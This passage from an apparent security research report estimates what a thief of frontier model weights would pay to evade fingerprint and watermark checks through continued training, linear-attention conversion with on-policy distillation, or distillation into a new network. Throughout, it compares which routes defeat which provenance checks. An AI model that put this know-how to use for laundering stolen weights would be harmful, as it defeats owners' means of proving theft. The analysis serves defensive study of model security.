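In *modelDNA*, Bin Adil and Aamir (2026) tested a tool that combines four kinds of weight comparison. It identified the right parent for all 13 descendants in a set of public models, with no false alarms in 107 other comparisons. The tool relies mainly on how the spread of the attention weights varies from layer to layer. When Zeng and colleagues tested that signal alone on their ten continued-training pairs, it caught only three at a 1% false-alarm rate, so the tool's results may not hold for heavily retrained models.

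The fingerprint check in *Model-intrinsic, Weight-level, and Training-free Spectral Fingerprinting for Large Language Models* missed 3 of 30 pairs of related models and wrongly flagged 4 of 90 unrelated pairs.

Bin Adil and Aamir warn that evaders have defeated fingerprints that researchers believed to be robust. They recommend combining independent kinds of evidence so that the costs of evasion add up. The total may be less than the sum of the separate costs, because one long training run could lower several scores at once, but the thief must pay at least the cost of passing the hardest check.

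For a thief who faces AWM, the prices in the table are therefore best treated as the cost of one serious attempt. An analyst also needs to estimate the chance that an attempt succeeds, and current evidence does little to narrow that estimate.

### How implanted marks survive

The largest published set of implanted marks comes from Nasery, Hayase and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Fingerprinting of Large Language Models*. They trained Llama-3.1-8B to give prearranged replies to 24,576 prompts, with little loss on a standard set of six ability tests. The prompts are ordinary English, and each reply is a sensible but slightly unlikely next word. Having many prompts helps an owner because a prompt revealed in a dispute can't be used again.

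Researchers fine-tuned marked models on Alpaca, a public set of 52,000 instructions with answers, to see how many marks survive. Two passes over it come to very roughly 10 million tokens. In a model with 1,024 marks, 77% survived, and in one with 8,192, more than 60% did. As the owner adds more marks, the proportion that survive falls but the number that survive rises.

The choice of reply strongly affects how many marks survive. When the researchers paired English prompts with random replies, only 9% of 1,024 marks survived. Survival also trades off against the model's ability. Without the steps they took to protect general performance, 97% of their own marks survived, but the average test score was 58.0 instead of 61.1.

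The owner doesn't need all the marks to survive. For each prompt, the owner secretly picks the reply at random from k plausible candidates, so an unrelated model has at most a 1 in k chance of giving it. If the owner tries M prompts and requires at least m matches, Nasery and colleagues show that

false-alarm rate ≤ exp(−(2/M) × (m − M/k)²)

In the main tests, k was 3. With 1,024 prompts, 426 matches bring the false-alarm rate below one in a million, so the owner can still link the model to the original if about 42% of the marks survive. With 8,192 prompts, 36% is enough. Survival rates after training on Alpaca are well above both thresholds. The formula is also conservative, because most unrelated models had much less than a 10% chance of giving the secret reply, so an owner would probably need fewer surviving marks.

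More fine-tuning removes more marks. Nasery and colleagues found that the number of surviving marks falls roughly with the logarithm of the number of examples, so going from 1,000 to 10,000 examples removes about as many marks as going from 10,000 to 100,000. The type of text also matters, since training on mathematics problems erased fewer marks than training on Alpaca did.

Other implanted marks have had mixed results in similar tests. In *Prompt2Fingerprint* (2026), most marked models kept their marks after fine-tuning on Alpaca and on medical conversations. In *KinGuard* (2026), two passes of fine-tuning on ordinary instruction data erased the marks of an earlier scheme, Chain & Hash, and made Instructional Fingerprinting's marks unreliable. KinGuard's own marks, which spread the secret through a body of related knowledge, lasted better.

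An owner can also put a mark directly in the weights, though reading it requires the weights file. In *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026) hid a 128-bit code in one layer to record when and where a copy of the model was stored. Such a code could help an owner both prove a theft and find out how it happened. Adding it took a tenth of a second on one Nvidia A100 chip. After fine-tuning on 1.2 million tokens, fewer than 3% of the stored bits were wrong, and error correction recovered the whole code. Brown and colleagues did not test it against deliberate removal.

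All of these tests used ordinary fine-tuning. In *Are Robust LLM Fingerprints Adversarially Robust?*, Nasery, Contente and colleagues (2025) later defeated ten published output-level schemes, wholly or in part, while keeping the models useful. Most of these schemes used implanted marks.

The tests also involved far less training than a thief could do. Fine-tuning the invented frontier model on 10 million tokens takes 6 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, or less than a fifth of a second on the large cluster, not counting the time to load the model. Coder's extra training was about 550,000 times longer than the Alpaca test and more than four million times longer than the test by Brown and colleagues. A set that loses a quarter of its marks after 10 million tokens is unlikely to survive trillions, although nobody seems to have tested this.

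An implanted mark therefore adds little to the cost of disguising the weights if the thief already plans a long training run, apart from any extra spending to be more certain that no mark is left.

### The text it takes and the skills it damages

A run on the scale of Coder's needs between 5.5 trillion and about 12 trillion tokens of text, depending on which of the first two rows of the price table applies. Finding that much text is not a serious obstacle, since FineWeb, a public collection of web pages, contains about 15 trillion tokens. Matching the quality of the owner's training text is harder, because a frontier developer will usually have filtered its text more carefully and added a good deal of text that it bought or generated.

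The thief could have the stolen model write some of the text. Generating 5.5 trillion tokens with the invented model takes 1.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP, a third of the compute needed to train on them. In practice, generation would cost more than a third as much as training, because it uses chips less efficiently and the thief would have to throw away some of the results.

The damage to skills learned after pretraining is harder to price and could be more expensive. A frontier model learns to follow instructions, use tools and work through long problems mostly in later stages of training, including reinforcement learning. Neural networks trained on new material tend to lose abilities that the material doesn't exercise, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. Months of training on web pages and source code would exercise few of these skills.

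AWM's ten continued-training pairs can't show how much continued training would damage the skills a model learns after its base training, such as following instructions. In every pair, the developers started from a base model, which didn't have those skills yet. Alibaba, for example, taught Coder to follow instructions after the continued training. A finished frontier model would already have those skills, so a thief who trained it further would risk losing them.

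The implanted marks give a small measurement of how much a model forgets in further training, because they are among the last things it learned. In the main test by Nasery and colleagues, the model lost nearly a quarter of its 1,024 implanted replies after two passes over the Alpaca dataset. A skill practised over millions of exercises should be much harder to lose than a single odd reply, but the retraining that might hide a fingerprint is hundreds of thousands of times longer than those two passes.

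If the model does lose the skills, the thief has to teach them again without the owner's practice tasks and automatic graders, which are not in the stolen file. Pretraining the invented model on 40 trillion tokens would take 2.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, leaving about three quarters of the 10²⁶ total for later training. If the thief had to repeat a quarter of that later training, it would take 1.9 × 10²⁵ FLOP, or nearly six days on the large cluster. This is more than twice the compute needed for the retraining in the table's second row.

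The split between pretraining and later training is a guess and will vary by model, but an estimate that counts only the retraining could easily miss most of the cost. A thief will spend less if they want the model for one purpose, such as programming, and can accept worse performance elsewhere. Using the unaltered original as a teacher to repair the damage will also reduce the cost.

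## Pricing conversion to a different architecture

Unlike continued training, conversion changes a model's structure. A thief could replace part of the stolen model and then retrain it briefly to recover its ability. Developers also do this for reasons unrelated to theft, and they publish what it costs. One conversion of a model with 405 billion parameters took 454 GPU-hours, or about $900 at $2 per GPU-hour. Conversion is cheap because it keeps most of the original network, but a fingerprint check can compare the parts that remain with the owner's model.

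### Why developers replace attention

Most large language models use attention to let each token draw on the tokens before it. An attention layer turns every token into three lists of numbers, called a query, a key and a value. It compares the newest token's query with all the earlier keys, then averages the earlier values, giving most weight to the closest matches. The layer has to store every key and value, so a long document takes up a lot of memory and each new token takes longer to process than the last.

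Linear attention keeps a single table of fixed size instead. Each token adds its key k and value v to the table S, and the layer reads from the table with the query q:

S_new = S_old + v · kᵀ

output = S_new · q

If each list has 128 numbers, ordinary attention stores 256 numbers per token, and the table holds 128 × 128, or 16,384. Attention needs as much memory as the table after 64 tokens, and 2,000 times as much after 128,000 tokens. But earlier tokens blur together in the table, so a model that uses only linear attention is worse at finding an exact name or number from many pages back.

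Many developers therefore build hybrids, which use full attention in some layers and linear attention in the rest. *Morphing into Hybrid Attention Models* (Lan, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes training a good hybrid from scratch as prohibitively expensive. Converting a finished model is much cheaper, and the result is cheaper to run than the original. In *Priming*, Chattopadhyay, Nunez and colleagues (2026) replaced half the attention layers in a 32-billion-parameter model, which roughly halved the memory it needed per conversation and let it write up to 2.3 times as fast at long contexts. A thief who wanted the model for long documents would get the same savings, which could cover part of the conversion's cost.

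### What published conversions cost

The conversions in the table below used between 40 million and 600 billion training tokens. The lowest figure comes from *LoLCATs* (Zhang, Arora and colleagues, 2024), which covers conversions of models with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters. *Accelerating Long-Context Decoding in Large-Scale Hybrid LLMs Without Retraining* (Batista, Vatai and Wahib, 2026) lists the costs of many other conversions, including HALO and Jet-Nemotron. *On-Policy Attention Linearization* (Raje, Nayak and colleagues, 2026) introduces a method called OPAL and also tests models that other groups converted. *Untangling Component Imbalance in Hybrid Linear Attention Conversion Methods* (Benfeghoul, Delgado and colleagues, 2025) retests LoLCATs.

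Each percentage below is the converted model's score divided by the original's. "Retrieval" means finding planted facts in long texts, and a dash means these sources give no figure.

| Conversion | Training tokens | GPU time | Largest model | Ability kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LoLCATs | 40 million at 8B | 144 H100-hours at 70B, 454 at 405B | 405B | At 8B: 97% on six short tests |
| HALO | 2.3 billion | – | 8B | At 4B: 94% of commonsense, 58% of retrieval, 11% of mathematics |
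| OPAL | 3 billion | Ran on 3 or 4 H100s or H200s | 7B | 87–94% of commonsense, all of retrieval, 83–93% of mathematics |
| Zebra-Llama | 11 billion at 8B | – | 8B | 97% of commonsense, 68% of retrieval, 60% of mathematics |
| Priming | Under 150 billion at 8B | – | 32B | About 99% on reasoning tests |
| Jet-Nemotron | 600 billion | 18,328 H100-hours at 2B | 4B | – |

Priming's 32-billion-parameter model scored 3.8 points higher than the original model, because it also received further training in reasoning. The 99% figure is relative to a copy of the original that received the same training, which is the fairer measure of what the conversion itself lost.

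Short tests can miss most of the damage, so an analyst who relied on them alone could badly overestimate what was left of a stolen model. QRWKV6-7B, a converted model that Raje and colleagues tested, kept 97% of the original model's commonsense score but retrieved almost none of the planted facts. The comparison favours OPAL because its developers trained their models on mathematics and retrieval tasks, while other groups may have had different aims.

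Short tests also overstate how well LoLCATs works. It combines linear attention with ordinary attention over a short window of recent tokens. When Benfeghoul and colleagues switched off the linear part of a published LoLCATs model, it kept 98% of the original's average score. When they switched off the window, it kept only 47%, about the same as with no attention at all, because guessing earns many marks on multiple-choice tests. Even with both parts working, its score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, fell from 68 to 59. Batista and colleagues add that LoLCATs failed its only long-context test, finding a passkey in 8,000 tokens, unless its developers had converted the model on that same task.

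The 454 hours for converting the 405-billion-parameter model would therefore produce one that handles short questions fairly well. At 40% utilisation, the original training of Llama 3.1 405B would take about 28 million H100-hours, some 60,000 times as many.

### The bill for a frontier model

Even the expensive methods would cost little at frontier scale. Training the hypothetical model with 100 billion active parameters on Priming's 150 billion tokens would take 9 × 10²² FLOP, which is 38 minutes on 100,000 H100s and costs about $130,000. Training it on Jet-Nemotron's 600 billion tokens would take two and a half hours and cost about $510,000.

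Scaling by the share of pretraining gives nearly the same answer. Priming's 150 billion tokens are about 0.4% of the 36 trillion that Alibaba used to pretrain Qwen3-8B. The same share of the invented model's 40 trillion tokens is 167 billion.

These estimates are probably too low. The same arithmetic gives about 5,000 H100-hours for the 2-billion-parameter Jet-Nemotron model, but its developers used 18,328. If converting the invented model exceeded its estimate by the same factor, Jet-Nemotron's method would cost $1.8 million and take about nine hours. An OC4 operation, with RAND's budget limit of $10 million, could afford that several times over.

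The engineering would probably take longer than the computing. Chattopadhyay and colleagues had to write new software to train their converted models on long texts and to run them efficiently. They have since published it, which reduces the work for others, but a thief would still have to adapt it to a much larger model and test the result.

Prices are also falling, so an estimate based on conversions from 2025 could easily be too high. Developers have to decide which layers should keep full attention, and the method behind Jet-Nemotron uses 50 billion tokens for that choice alone. The method that Lan and colleagues published in June 2026 needs 20 million. Its successor, described in *On-Policy Morphing into Hybrid Attention Models* (Lan, Wang and colleagues, 2026), takes 0.72 to 3.57 GPU-hours for models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters.

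### Using the original to repair the copy

OPAL is especially relevant to theft because it repairs the converted model with the help of the original, which a thief has.

Raje and colleagues applied it to Qwen3-4B, from Alibaba, and MiMo-7B-RL-0530, from Xiaomi. Both have 36 layers. The researchers kept full attention in every fourth layer and put linear attention in the other 27, or 75% of the total. They then trained each model on about 3 billion tokens:

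- 100 million to make each new layer imitate the layer it replaced
- 900 million to make the whole model imitate the original's predictions on existing text
- 2 billion that the converted model wrote itself, with the original correcting it

The last stage deals with errors that build up in long answers, which the other stages don't fix. Linear attention makes small errors, and as the converted model writes, each one becomes part of the text it reads next. The model can drift far from anything in its training text and end up repeating itself or writing about something unrelated. Training it to imitate the original on existing text doesn't teach it to recover.

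So the converted model, the student, writes its own answers. The original, the teacher, reads them and computes the probabilities it would have given to every possible next token at each point. Training moves the student's probabilities closer to the teacher's. The measure of the gap is the reverse KL divergence, which at each position is

D = Σ p_student × ln(p_student / p_teacher)

with the sum running over all tokens in the vocabulary. Suppose the student gives one token a probability of 60% and another 40%, while the teacher gives them 90% and 10%. Then D = 0.6 × ln(0.6/0.9) + 0.4 × ln(0.4/0.1), or about 0.31. It falls to zero when the two models agree. Because the student wrote the text, the teacher's corrections come exactly where the student's own mistakes have taken it.

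Researchers call this on-policy distillation, and it worked much better than the alternatives. After 400 million tokens of it, the converted Qwen3-4B solved 33% of the problems from the 2024 AIME, a difficult American school mathematics competition. After training for just as long on existing text, or on answers written by the original model, it solved about 17%.

With the full 2 billion tokens, the results were as follows.

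| Test | Qwen3-4B, original | Qwen3-4B, converted | MiMo-7B, original | MiMo-7B, converted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commonsense, average of six tests | 68.6 | 59.6 | 61.9 | 58.0 |
| Retrieval, up to 32,000 tokens | 99.9 | 100.0 | 97.0 | 97.7 |
| Mathematics, average | 81.1 | 67.6 | 77.3 | 72.2 |
| AIME 2024, one attempt | 73.8 | 52.5 | 73.3 | 65.4 |

The losses were largest on hard problems. The converted Qwen3-4B kept 83% of its mathematics average but only 71% of its AIME 2024 score. AIME scores were still rising when training ended, so more of the same training might have raised them further.

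The perfect retrieval result probably overstates slightly how well the conversion preserved the model's ability, because the training included made-up retrieval tasks much like the ones in the test. On one kind of task at 32,000 tokens, the converted MiMo scored 100% while the original scored 76%, which seems to reflect that training more than preserved ability.

On-policy distillation needs a teacher that gives its full probabilities on billions of tokens generated by the student, and a thief with the weights has one. For the invented model, distilling on 2 billion tokens would take about 2 × 10²¹ FLOP, including generating the student's text, running the teacher on it and training the student. The earlier allowance for skills lost in continued training assumed repeating a quarter of a frontier model's later training, which would take nearly 10,000 times as much compute. That allowance may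 therefore be far too high when the thief still has the undamaged original weights.

How far this carries over to frontier skills is uncertain. OPAL's student models generated at most 32,000 tokens at a time, mostly on mathematics and retrieval. Restoring a model's ability to work on a software project for a day would presumably require training on much longer outputs and realistic tasks, and the stolen file doesn't include those tasks.

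The repair could also help the owner. It trains the copy to give the same probabilities as the original, so natural fingerprints in the model's answers may well survive. This is an inference from the aim of the training, not the result of a fingerprint test.

### What the copy inherits

OPAL needs only 3 billion tokens because the student starts with most of the original's weights. It keeps the embedding table, the feed-forward blocks (which process each token separately), the normalisation layers, the output layer and the nine remaining attention layers. In the converted Qwen3-4B, the 27 new layers contain 1.14 billion of the 4.55 billion parameters, and the other 75% are in parts kept from the original. For MiMo the figure is 78%. The new layers also start from the original's query, key and value matrices where these fit.

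Priming inherits the same parts and keeps more of the attention layers. LoLCATs changes still less, adding new weights equal to about 0.2% of an 8-billion-parameter model and making a small adjustment to the existing attention matrices.

A weight-level check can compare all these inherited parts. AWM, for example, averages its scores for the query and key matrices over all the layers. Suppose, pessimistically for the owner, that OPAL's 27 new layers each scored zero, while the nine inherited attention layers scored close to 100%. The average would be about 25%, still far above the 1.5% scored by the closest unrelated pair. If the thief also continued training for as long as Qwen2.5-Coder did, and the nine layers' scores fell to 38%, as Coder's average did, the average over all the layers would be about 9.5%.

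This is an inference, because the 60 related pairs that Zeng and colleagues used to test AWM don't include a model whose developer had replaced attention with linear attention. The check might also need adapting to work on the new layers. A direct test should be fairly easy, because Priming's converted models are public and an AWM comparison takes less than a minute.

Conversion would defeat some other checks outright, such as the exact test by Zhu and colleagues, which works only if both models have the same architecture. Another inference is that checks on internal representations, such as TrFP, have a better chance of working, because OPAL trains the new layers to produce the same representations as the old ones.

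A thief who kept fewer of the original weights would leave less for a fingerprint check to compare but would have to retrain more. Keeping none of them would mean distilling the model into a new network, which has a very different price.

### How AWM copes with pruned and expanded models

The nearest direct evidence comes from models that developers restructured in other ways. Pruning removes parts of a network to make it smaller. To expand a model into a mixture of experts, developers turn its feed-forward blocks into experts and train it further. Zeng and colleagues tested ten pruned models and ten expanded ones. The table gives the extremes and a few in between, with scores in standard deviations and the approximate similarity they imply.

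| Original | Descendant | Change | AWM score | Similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | LLaMA-MoE-v2 | Expansion | 332 | 93% |
| Mistral-7B | Nous-Hermes-2-Mixtral | Expansion | 239 | 67% |
| Qwen-1.8B | Qwen1.5-MoE | Expansion | 173 | 49% |
| MiniCPM-2B | MiniCPM-MoE | Expansion | 150 | 42% |
| Llama-3-8B | Minitron-4B-Depth | Pruning | 344 | 97% |
| Llama-2-7B | Sheared-LLaMA-1.3B, before retraining | Pruning | 318 | 89% |
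| Llama-2-7B | Sheared-LLaMA-1.3B, after retraining | Pruning | 298 | 84% |
| Llama-3-8B | Llama 3.2 3B | Pruning | 106 | 30% |
| Llama-3-8B | Llama 3.2 1B | Pruning | 12 | 4% |

Expansion never came close to hiding a model's origin. Even MiniCPM-MoE, the lowest of the ten, scored higher than Qwen2.5-Coder.

The result for Llama 3.2 1B is the most worrying for owners. Its similarity of 4% is not far above the 1.5% of the most similar pair of unrelated models, so an owner would probably want other evidence before going to court. Its score on HuRef, the older check, was only 0.33, which is no better than chance.

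Pruning alone doesn't seem to explain such a low score. Sheared-LLaMA-1.3B is nearly as small compared with its original, but its similarity was 89% straight after pruning. The Llama 3.2 models probably differ because of the amount of training, which was up to 9 trillion tokens according to Meta's *Llama 3.2 1B* model card. During this training, Meta used the outputs of Llama 3.1 8B and 70B as targets to recover performance after pruning. Llama 3.2 3B had the same token budget and kept a similarity of 30%, so the amount pruned probably matters as well.

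Meta spent 370,000 H100-hours on the smaller model, which has just 1.2 billion parameters. At $2 an hour, that comes to $740,000. The model is also much less capable. In tests by Raje and colleagues, the instruction-tuned version of Llama 3.2 1B averaged 15% in mathematics and 58% on commonsense, compared with 36% and 73% for Llama 3.1 8B. A thief who stole a frontier model to get ahead would have little use for a version reduced that far.

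Training the invented model on 9 trillion tokens without shrinking it would take 5.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, about a day and a half on the large cluster. This probably would not lower its similarity nearly as much, since Coder, which kept its full size, was still at 38% after 5.5 trillion tokens.

### Larger models and models that are already hybrids

Batista and colleagues write that conversions with long-context results beyond 8,000 tokens have been limited to models of at most 8 billion parameters. Priming is an exception, with a 32-billion-parameter model that handles 128,000 tokens. The invented frontier model has 1,000 billion parameters in total, about 30 times as many as the Priming model, so its estimated price is a long extrapolation.

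A thief should expect to pay for some failed attempts, because the methods don't seem to scale up automatically and the results depend on the type of replacement. When Zhang and colleagues trained the replacements for all 126 attention layers of Llama 3.1 405B together, the converted model didn't work, and they had to train the layers in smaller groups. Raje and colleagues gave MiMo-7B a compressed form of attention that DeepSeek uses in its models. After 3 billion tokens of retraining, the model's score on a standard set of mathematics problems had fallen from 97% to 27%.

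Many leading models are also hybrids, including Qwen3.5, Gemma 4, gpt-oss and Kimi K3. Qwen3.5-27B has full attention in only 16 of its 64 layers. Converting a model like this would change much less of it than OPAL changed in Qwen3-4B, leaving more unchanged weights for a weight-level check to compare. It would probably also damage the model more, because the full-attention layers are the only ones with direct access to the whole text.

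## Pricing distillation into a newly initialised network

A converted model keeps most of the stolen weights, so a weight-level check can compare them with the originals. In distillation, the thief instead trains a separate network, the student, to reproduce the outputs of the stolen model, the teacher. If the student starts from random weights, it learns to behave like the teacher without reusing any of the teacher's weights.

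Tests of common origin then have nothing to detect. AWM, for instance, searches for the best pairing between the columns of two embedding tables. The student learned its columns during its own training, so even the best pairing should match no better than one between two unrelated models.

Huang, Tong and Chen (2026), in *Fingerprinting Multimodal Large Language Models*, tested fingerprint checks on 64 distilled models, or students, one for each combination of four teachers, four student models and four sets of training data. They ran four checks, including HuRef and REEF, that read a model's weights, internal representations or gradients. The checks had AUCs between 0.49 and 0.51. AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen student scores higher than a randomly chosen unrelated model, so 0.5 is chance level. With the threshold set to allow 1% false alarms, none of the checks detected any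 of the students.

These students were existing models with their own weights, not new networks, and Huang and colleagues did not test AWM or TrFP. A student that had learned from its teacher for trillions of tokens might also represent text more like the teacher does, which could help a check like TrFP. But nothing published suggests that any weight-level check can recognise a distilled student, so distillation is the most thorough of the three routes. It is also the most expensive, unless the thief already owns a good model to teach.

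### Training the student from nothing

In ordinary pretraining, a model learns from the token that came next in the text. After "She poured the coffee into a", it might learn only that the next word was "mug". In distillation, a teacher model gives a probability for every word, so the student also learns that "cup" was nearly as likely and "keyboard" much less likely. The student learns more from each token, so it may need fewer.

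Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Scaling Laws*, worked out when this pays. They trained students and teachers with 143 million to 12.6 billion parameters on up to 512 billion tokens, and fitted a formula to the student's loss, which measures how badly it predicts the next token. In simplified form:

L_student = L_teacher + g × (A/N^α + B/D^β)^γ

N is the number of parameters in the student and D is the number of tokens it learns from. A, B, α, β and γ are positive constants. A larger student or more text brings the student closer to its teacher. The full formula predicted the measured losses to within about 1%.

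The factor g depends on how good the teacher is compared with what the student could have achieved by ordinary training. It accounts for the capacity gap, in which a better teacher, beyond a certain point, produces a worse student because the student can no longer imitate it well. A thief who wants the full ability of a frontier model therefore probably needs a student that can learn about as much as the original could, which rules out most of the savings from using a small one.

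Busbridge and colleagues found that distillation beats ordinary training only up to a certain amount of compute or text, and that this limit rises with the size of the student. They also found that distillation is never worth it for a single student if the teacher has to be trained first. A thief avoids the expense of training the teacher because the owner has already paid for it.

The thief still has to run the teacher on all the text the student learns from:

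compute ≈ 6 × N_student × D + 2 × N_teacher × D

If the two models are the same size, running the teacher adds a third to the compute needed to train the student. Distillation then saves compute only if it cuts the number of training tokens by more than a quarter. If the student is smaller, running the teacher can take more compute than training the student. For a student with 20 billion active parameters and a teacher with 100 billion, training the student takes 120 billion operations per token and running the teacher takes 200 billion.

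The number of tokens a teacher would save at frontier scale is much less certain. The most useful estimate is in *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), an essay by the research group Epoch AI on whether companies with little compute can catch up with the leaders. Epoch AI thinks distillation might cut compute several-fold while keeping about 95% of the original's performance across a broad range of tests, but describes the evidence as patchy. Some of it comes from OpenAI's "mini" models, which plausibly have several times fewer parameters than the models they learned from. Human voters preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5-mini only about 56% of the time, but the mini models often do worse on questions that need a lot of knowledge.

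Epoch AI's upper bound, a sixfold saving in tokens, comes from Olmo 3, a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI. Some of that saving must be due to methods other than distillation, because *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) also describes new ways of selecting text and faster reinforcement learning.

Epoch AI also overstates the result in saying that Olmo 3 outperformed the best open models of its size. Ettinger and colleagues say only that it narrowed the gap to models such as Alibaba's Qwen 3 32B. Their updated model, Olmo 3.1 Think 32B, beat Qwen 3 32B on the 2025 AIME mathematics competition (78.1 to 70.9) but lost on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions (57.5 to 67.3). The model made at a sixfold saving was therefore not quite as capable as Qwen 3 32B.

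On the other hand, six isn't a strict limit for a weight thief, because Olmo 3 learned from synthetic text, whereas a thief could use the teacher's full probabilities throughout pretraining. But Busbridge and colleagues found that the advantage of distillation disappears when there is enough text. The hypothetical frontier model is trained on 400 tokens per active parameter, 20 times the ratio that researchers usually consider the most efficient use of compute. It is also eight times larger than the largest model in their study, even counting only active parameters.

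The table below therefore applies threefold and sixfold savings to the 10²⁶ FLOP needed to train from scratch, and adds one third for running a teacher of the same size. The third row assumes that the teacher saves tokens only in pretraining and that the thief has to repeat all the later training, including the reinforcement learning.

| Assumption | FLOP | Days on 100,000 H100s | Days on 16,384 H100s | Cost at $2 per chip-hour |
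|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sixfold saving on all training | 2.2 × 10²⁵ | 6.5 | 40 | $31 million |
| Threefold saving on all training | 4.4 × 10²⁵ | 13 | 79 | $62 million |
| Threefold saving on pretraining only | 8.7 × 10²⁵ | 25 | 155 | $122 million |
| No stolen model | 10²⁶ | 29 | 179 | $140 million |

The later training matters far more than the exact saving in pretraining. If using the teacher cut pretraining tokens sixfold but saved nothing afterwards, the total would fall only from 8.7 × 10²⁵ to 8.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and the thief would gain very little from the theft. None of these runs fits within the $10 million that RAND allows for an OC4 operation, whereas the most expensive conversion method came to about $1.8 million.

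The number of days on the cluster is also a minimum. The first Olmo 3 Think 32B took about 56 days on 1,024 H100s, from the start of training to the final evaluation, which would cost $2.75 million at $2 per GPU-hour. Pretraining and related stages took about 47 of those days. Later training took the other nine, and the developers ran each of its stages several times with different settings. They spent most of the 56 days applying a recipe they had already worked out. The updated version took another 21 days of reinforcement learning on 224 GPUs.

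Finding enough text is a smaller problem. The student in the second row needs about 13 trillion tokens for pretraining, fewer than FineWeb contains, and the teacher only has to process this text, not generate it.

### Teaching a base model the thief already owns

A thief with enough chips to use a frontier model probably already has other models. Distilling the stolen model into one of these is much cheaper than distilling it into a newly initialised network, because the student has already learned its languages and most of its facts. A weight-level check should link the student to the base model it started from, not to the stolen one. If that base was someone else's open model, the check would reveal that but give the victim no evidence of the theft.

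In the best-known legal and public example of this kind of distillation, the Chinese company DeepSeek used its reasoning model R1 to teach several of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models. According to Epoch AI, DeepSeek used 800,000 examples of around 5,000 tokens each, or about 4 billion tokens. The scores below are percentages. AIME and MATH test mathematics.

| Model | Active parameters | AIME | MATH | GPQA |
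|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, the teacher | 37 billion | 79.8 | 97.3 | 71.5 |
| Qwen student | 32 billion | 72.6 | 94.3 | 62.1 |
| Qwen student | 14 billion | 69.7 | 93.9 | 59.1 |
| Qwen student | 7 billion | 55.5 | 92.8 | 49.1 |
| Qwen student | 1.5 billion | 28.9 | 83.9 | 33.8 |

The largest student reached 91% of the teacher's score on AIME and 87% on GPQA, while the smallest reached 36% and 47%. The students differed little on MATH, an easier test, where even the smallest reached 86% of the teacher's score.

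Generating 4 billion tokens with the invented frontier model and training a student of the same size on them would take 3.2 × 10²¹ FLOP. That is less than a minute and a half on the large cluster, or about $4,500. The real cost would be somewhat higher, but even 25 times as many tokens would cost only about $112,000 by the same arithmetic.

The low price buys a narrow improvement, however. Ettinger and colleagues tested the 32-billion-parameter student alongside the version of Qwen2.5 32B that Alibaba itself had trained to follow instructions. (Their AIME score for the student is slightly different from the one above because they ran the test themselves.)

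| Test | Alibaba's version | R1's student |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 15.7 | 70.3 |
| LiveCodeBench, programming | 49.9 | 79.5 |
| GPQA, science | 44.6 | 61.8 |
| MMLU, general knowledge | 84.6 | 88.0 |
| PopQA, recall of facts | 28.0 | 26.7 |
| IFBench, following precise instructions | 36.7 | 23.8 |
| AlpacaEval 2, chat | 81.9 | 26.2 |

The student is far better at mathematics and programming but much worse at following instructions and at conversation. This probably depends on what the 800,000 examples covered, and a thief could generate a broader set. Factual recall may be harder to improve, because 4 billion tokens can't contain much of what a frontier model learned from trillions.

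Epoch AI also found that the compute saved by distillation varies by benchmark. Without distillation, a developer would need orders of magnitude more pretraining compute to match the students' MATH scores, but only several times more to match their GPQA scores. The several-fold estimate is for a model that is good at many things, so a thief who wants a specialist might save much more.

Reinforcement learning is the other large uncertainty. Epoch AI cites the researcher Nathan Lambert, who argues that models usually need to learn from their own trial and error, through large-scale reinforcement learning, to reason well in many kinds of task. The on-policy distillation that Raje and colleagues used to repair converted models might be a partial substitute, but nobody has published a test of whether it could replace most of a frontier model's reinforcement learning.

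If the thief had to repeat a quarter of the invented model's later training, the compute would cost about $27 million, roughly 6,000 times the cost of the 4 billion tokens of teaching. The thief would also still lack the owner's practice tasks.

### What a thief gets that a customer doesn't

Companies can also distil a rival's model by paying for its answers, so only part of a student model's ability should count as a benefit of the theft.

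Full probabilities are slow to reconstruct from answers. To estimate a 10% chance that the next word is "mug" to within about one percentage point, a customer would need to sample the next word about 900 times. It is hard to say how much full probabilities improve a frontier student, because Busbridge and colleagues mainly compare distillation with ordinary training, not with training on a teacher's sampled answers.

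Reasoning models work through a problem at length before answering, and many providers hide that work from customers. A thief with the weights can read all of it, but this advantage may be smaller than it seems. *Watermark Basins* (Chang, Elsahar et al., 2026) cites research in which outsiders recovered hidden reasoning from commercial services, or reconstructed much of its value for training.

A thief faces no rate limits or account bans, so they can also collect text much faster than a customer can. Epoch AI estimates that MiniMax, one of the Chinese companies that Anthropic accused of distilling Claude, may have obtained about 100 billion tokens in 10 million exchanges. The invented model could in principle generate that much in under ten minutes on the large cluster. A thief may also have stolen a model that its owner has never offered to the public, which customers cannot distil.

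### Marks the owner's service adds to its text

A student model has none of its teacher's weights, but it is trained on a great deal of its teacher's text. If that text is watermarked, the student may learn the watermark's pattern, an effect researchers call radioactivity.

The usual watermarking method uses a secret key and the last few tokens to choose half of the vocabulary as "green" at each step, and the service makes every green token slightly more likely. Readers don't notice, but anyone with the key can count the green tokens and find more than chance would produce. A student model trained on the text may also favour green tokens, though less strongly.

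Xu, Robey and colleagues (2026), in *Antidistillation Fingerprinting*, improved on this by asking which tokens would teach the pattern most effectively. The owner doesn't know what the student will look like, so a small "proxy" model stands in for it. The service changes each token's score in proportion to

Δ = q × (G − L)

where q is the probability the proxy gives to the token, G is 1 if the token is green and 0 if it isn't, and L is the proxy's total probability for all green tokens.

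Suppose the proxy gives "mug" 50%, "cup" 30%, "glass" 19% and "chalice" 1% for the coffee sentence, and "mug" and "chalice" are green. L is then 0.51. "Mug" gets 0.5 × 0.49, or about +0.25, and "cup" gets 0.3 × −0.51, or about −0.15. "Chalice" gets only about +0.005. The older method would have pushed "chalice" as hard as "mug". This would have produced odd sentences for little benefit, because a student would rarely consider "chalice".

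The formula approximates how much one training step on a token would raise the probability the proxy assigns to green tokens. Calculating this exactly would be far too slow, but the approximation needs only one extra forward pass through the proxy per token.

To test a suspect, the owner gives it many openings and counts how often its next token is green. With half the vocabulary green, n openings and a green share of s, the chance that an innocent model would do as well is at most

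p = exp(−2n × (s − 0.5)²)

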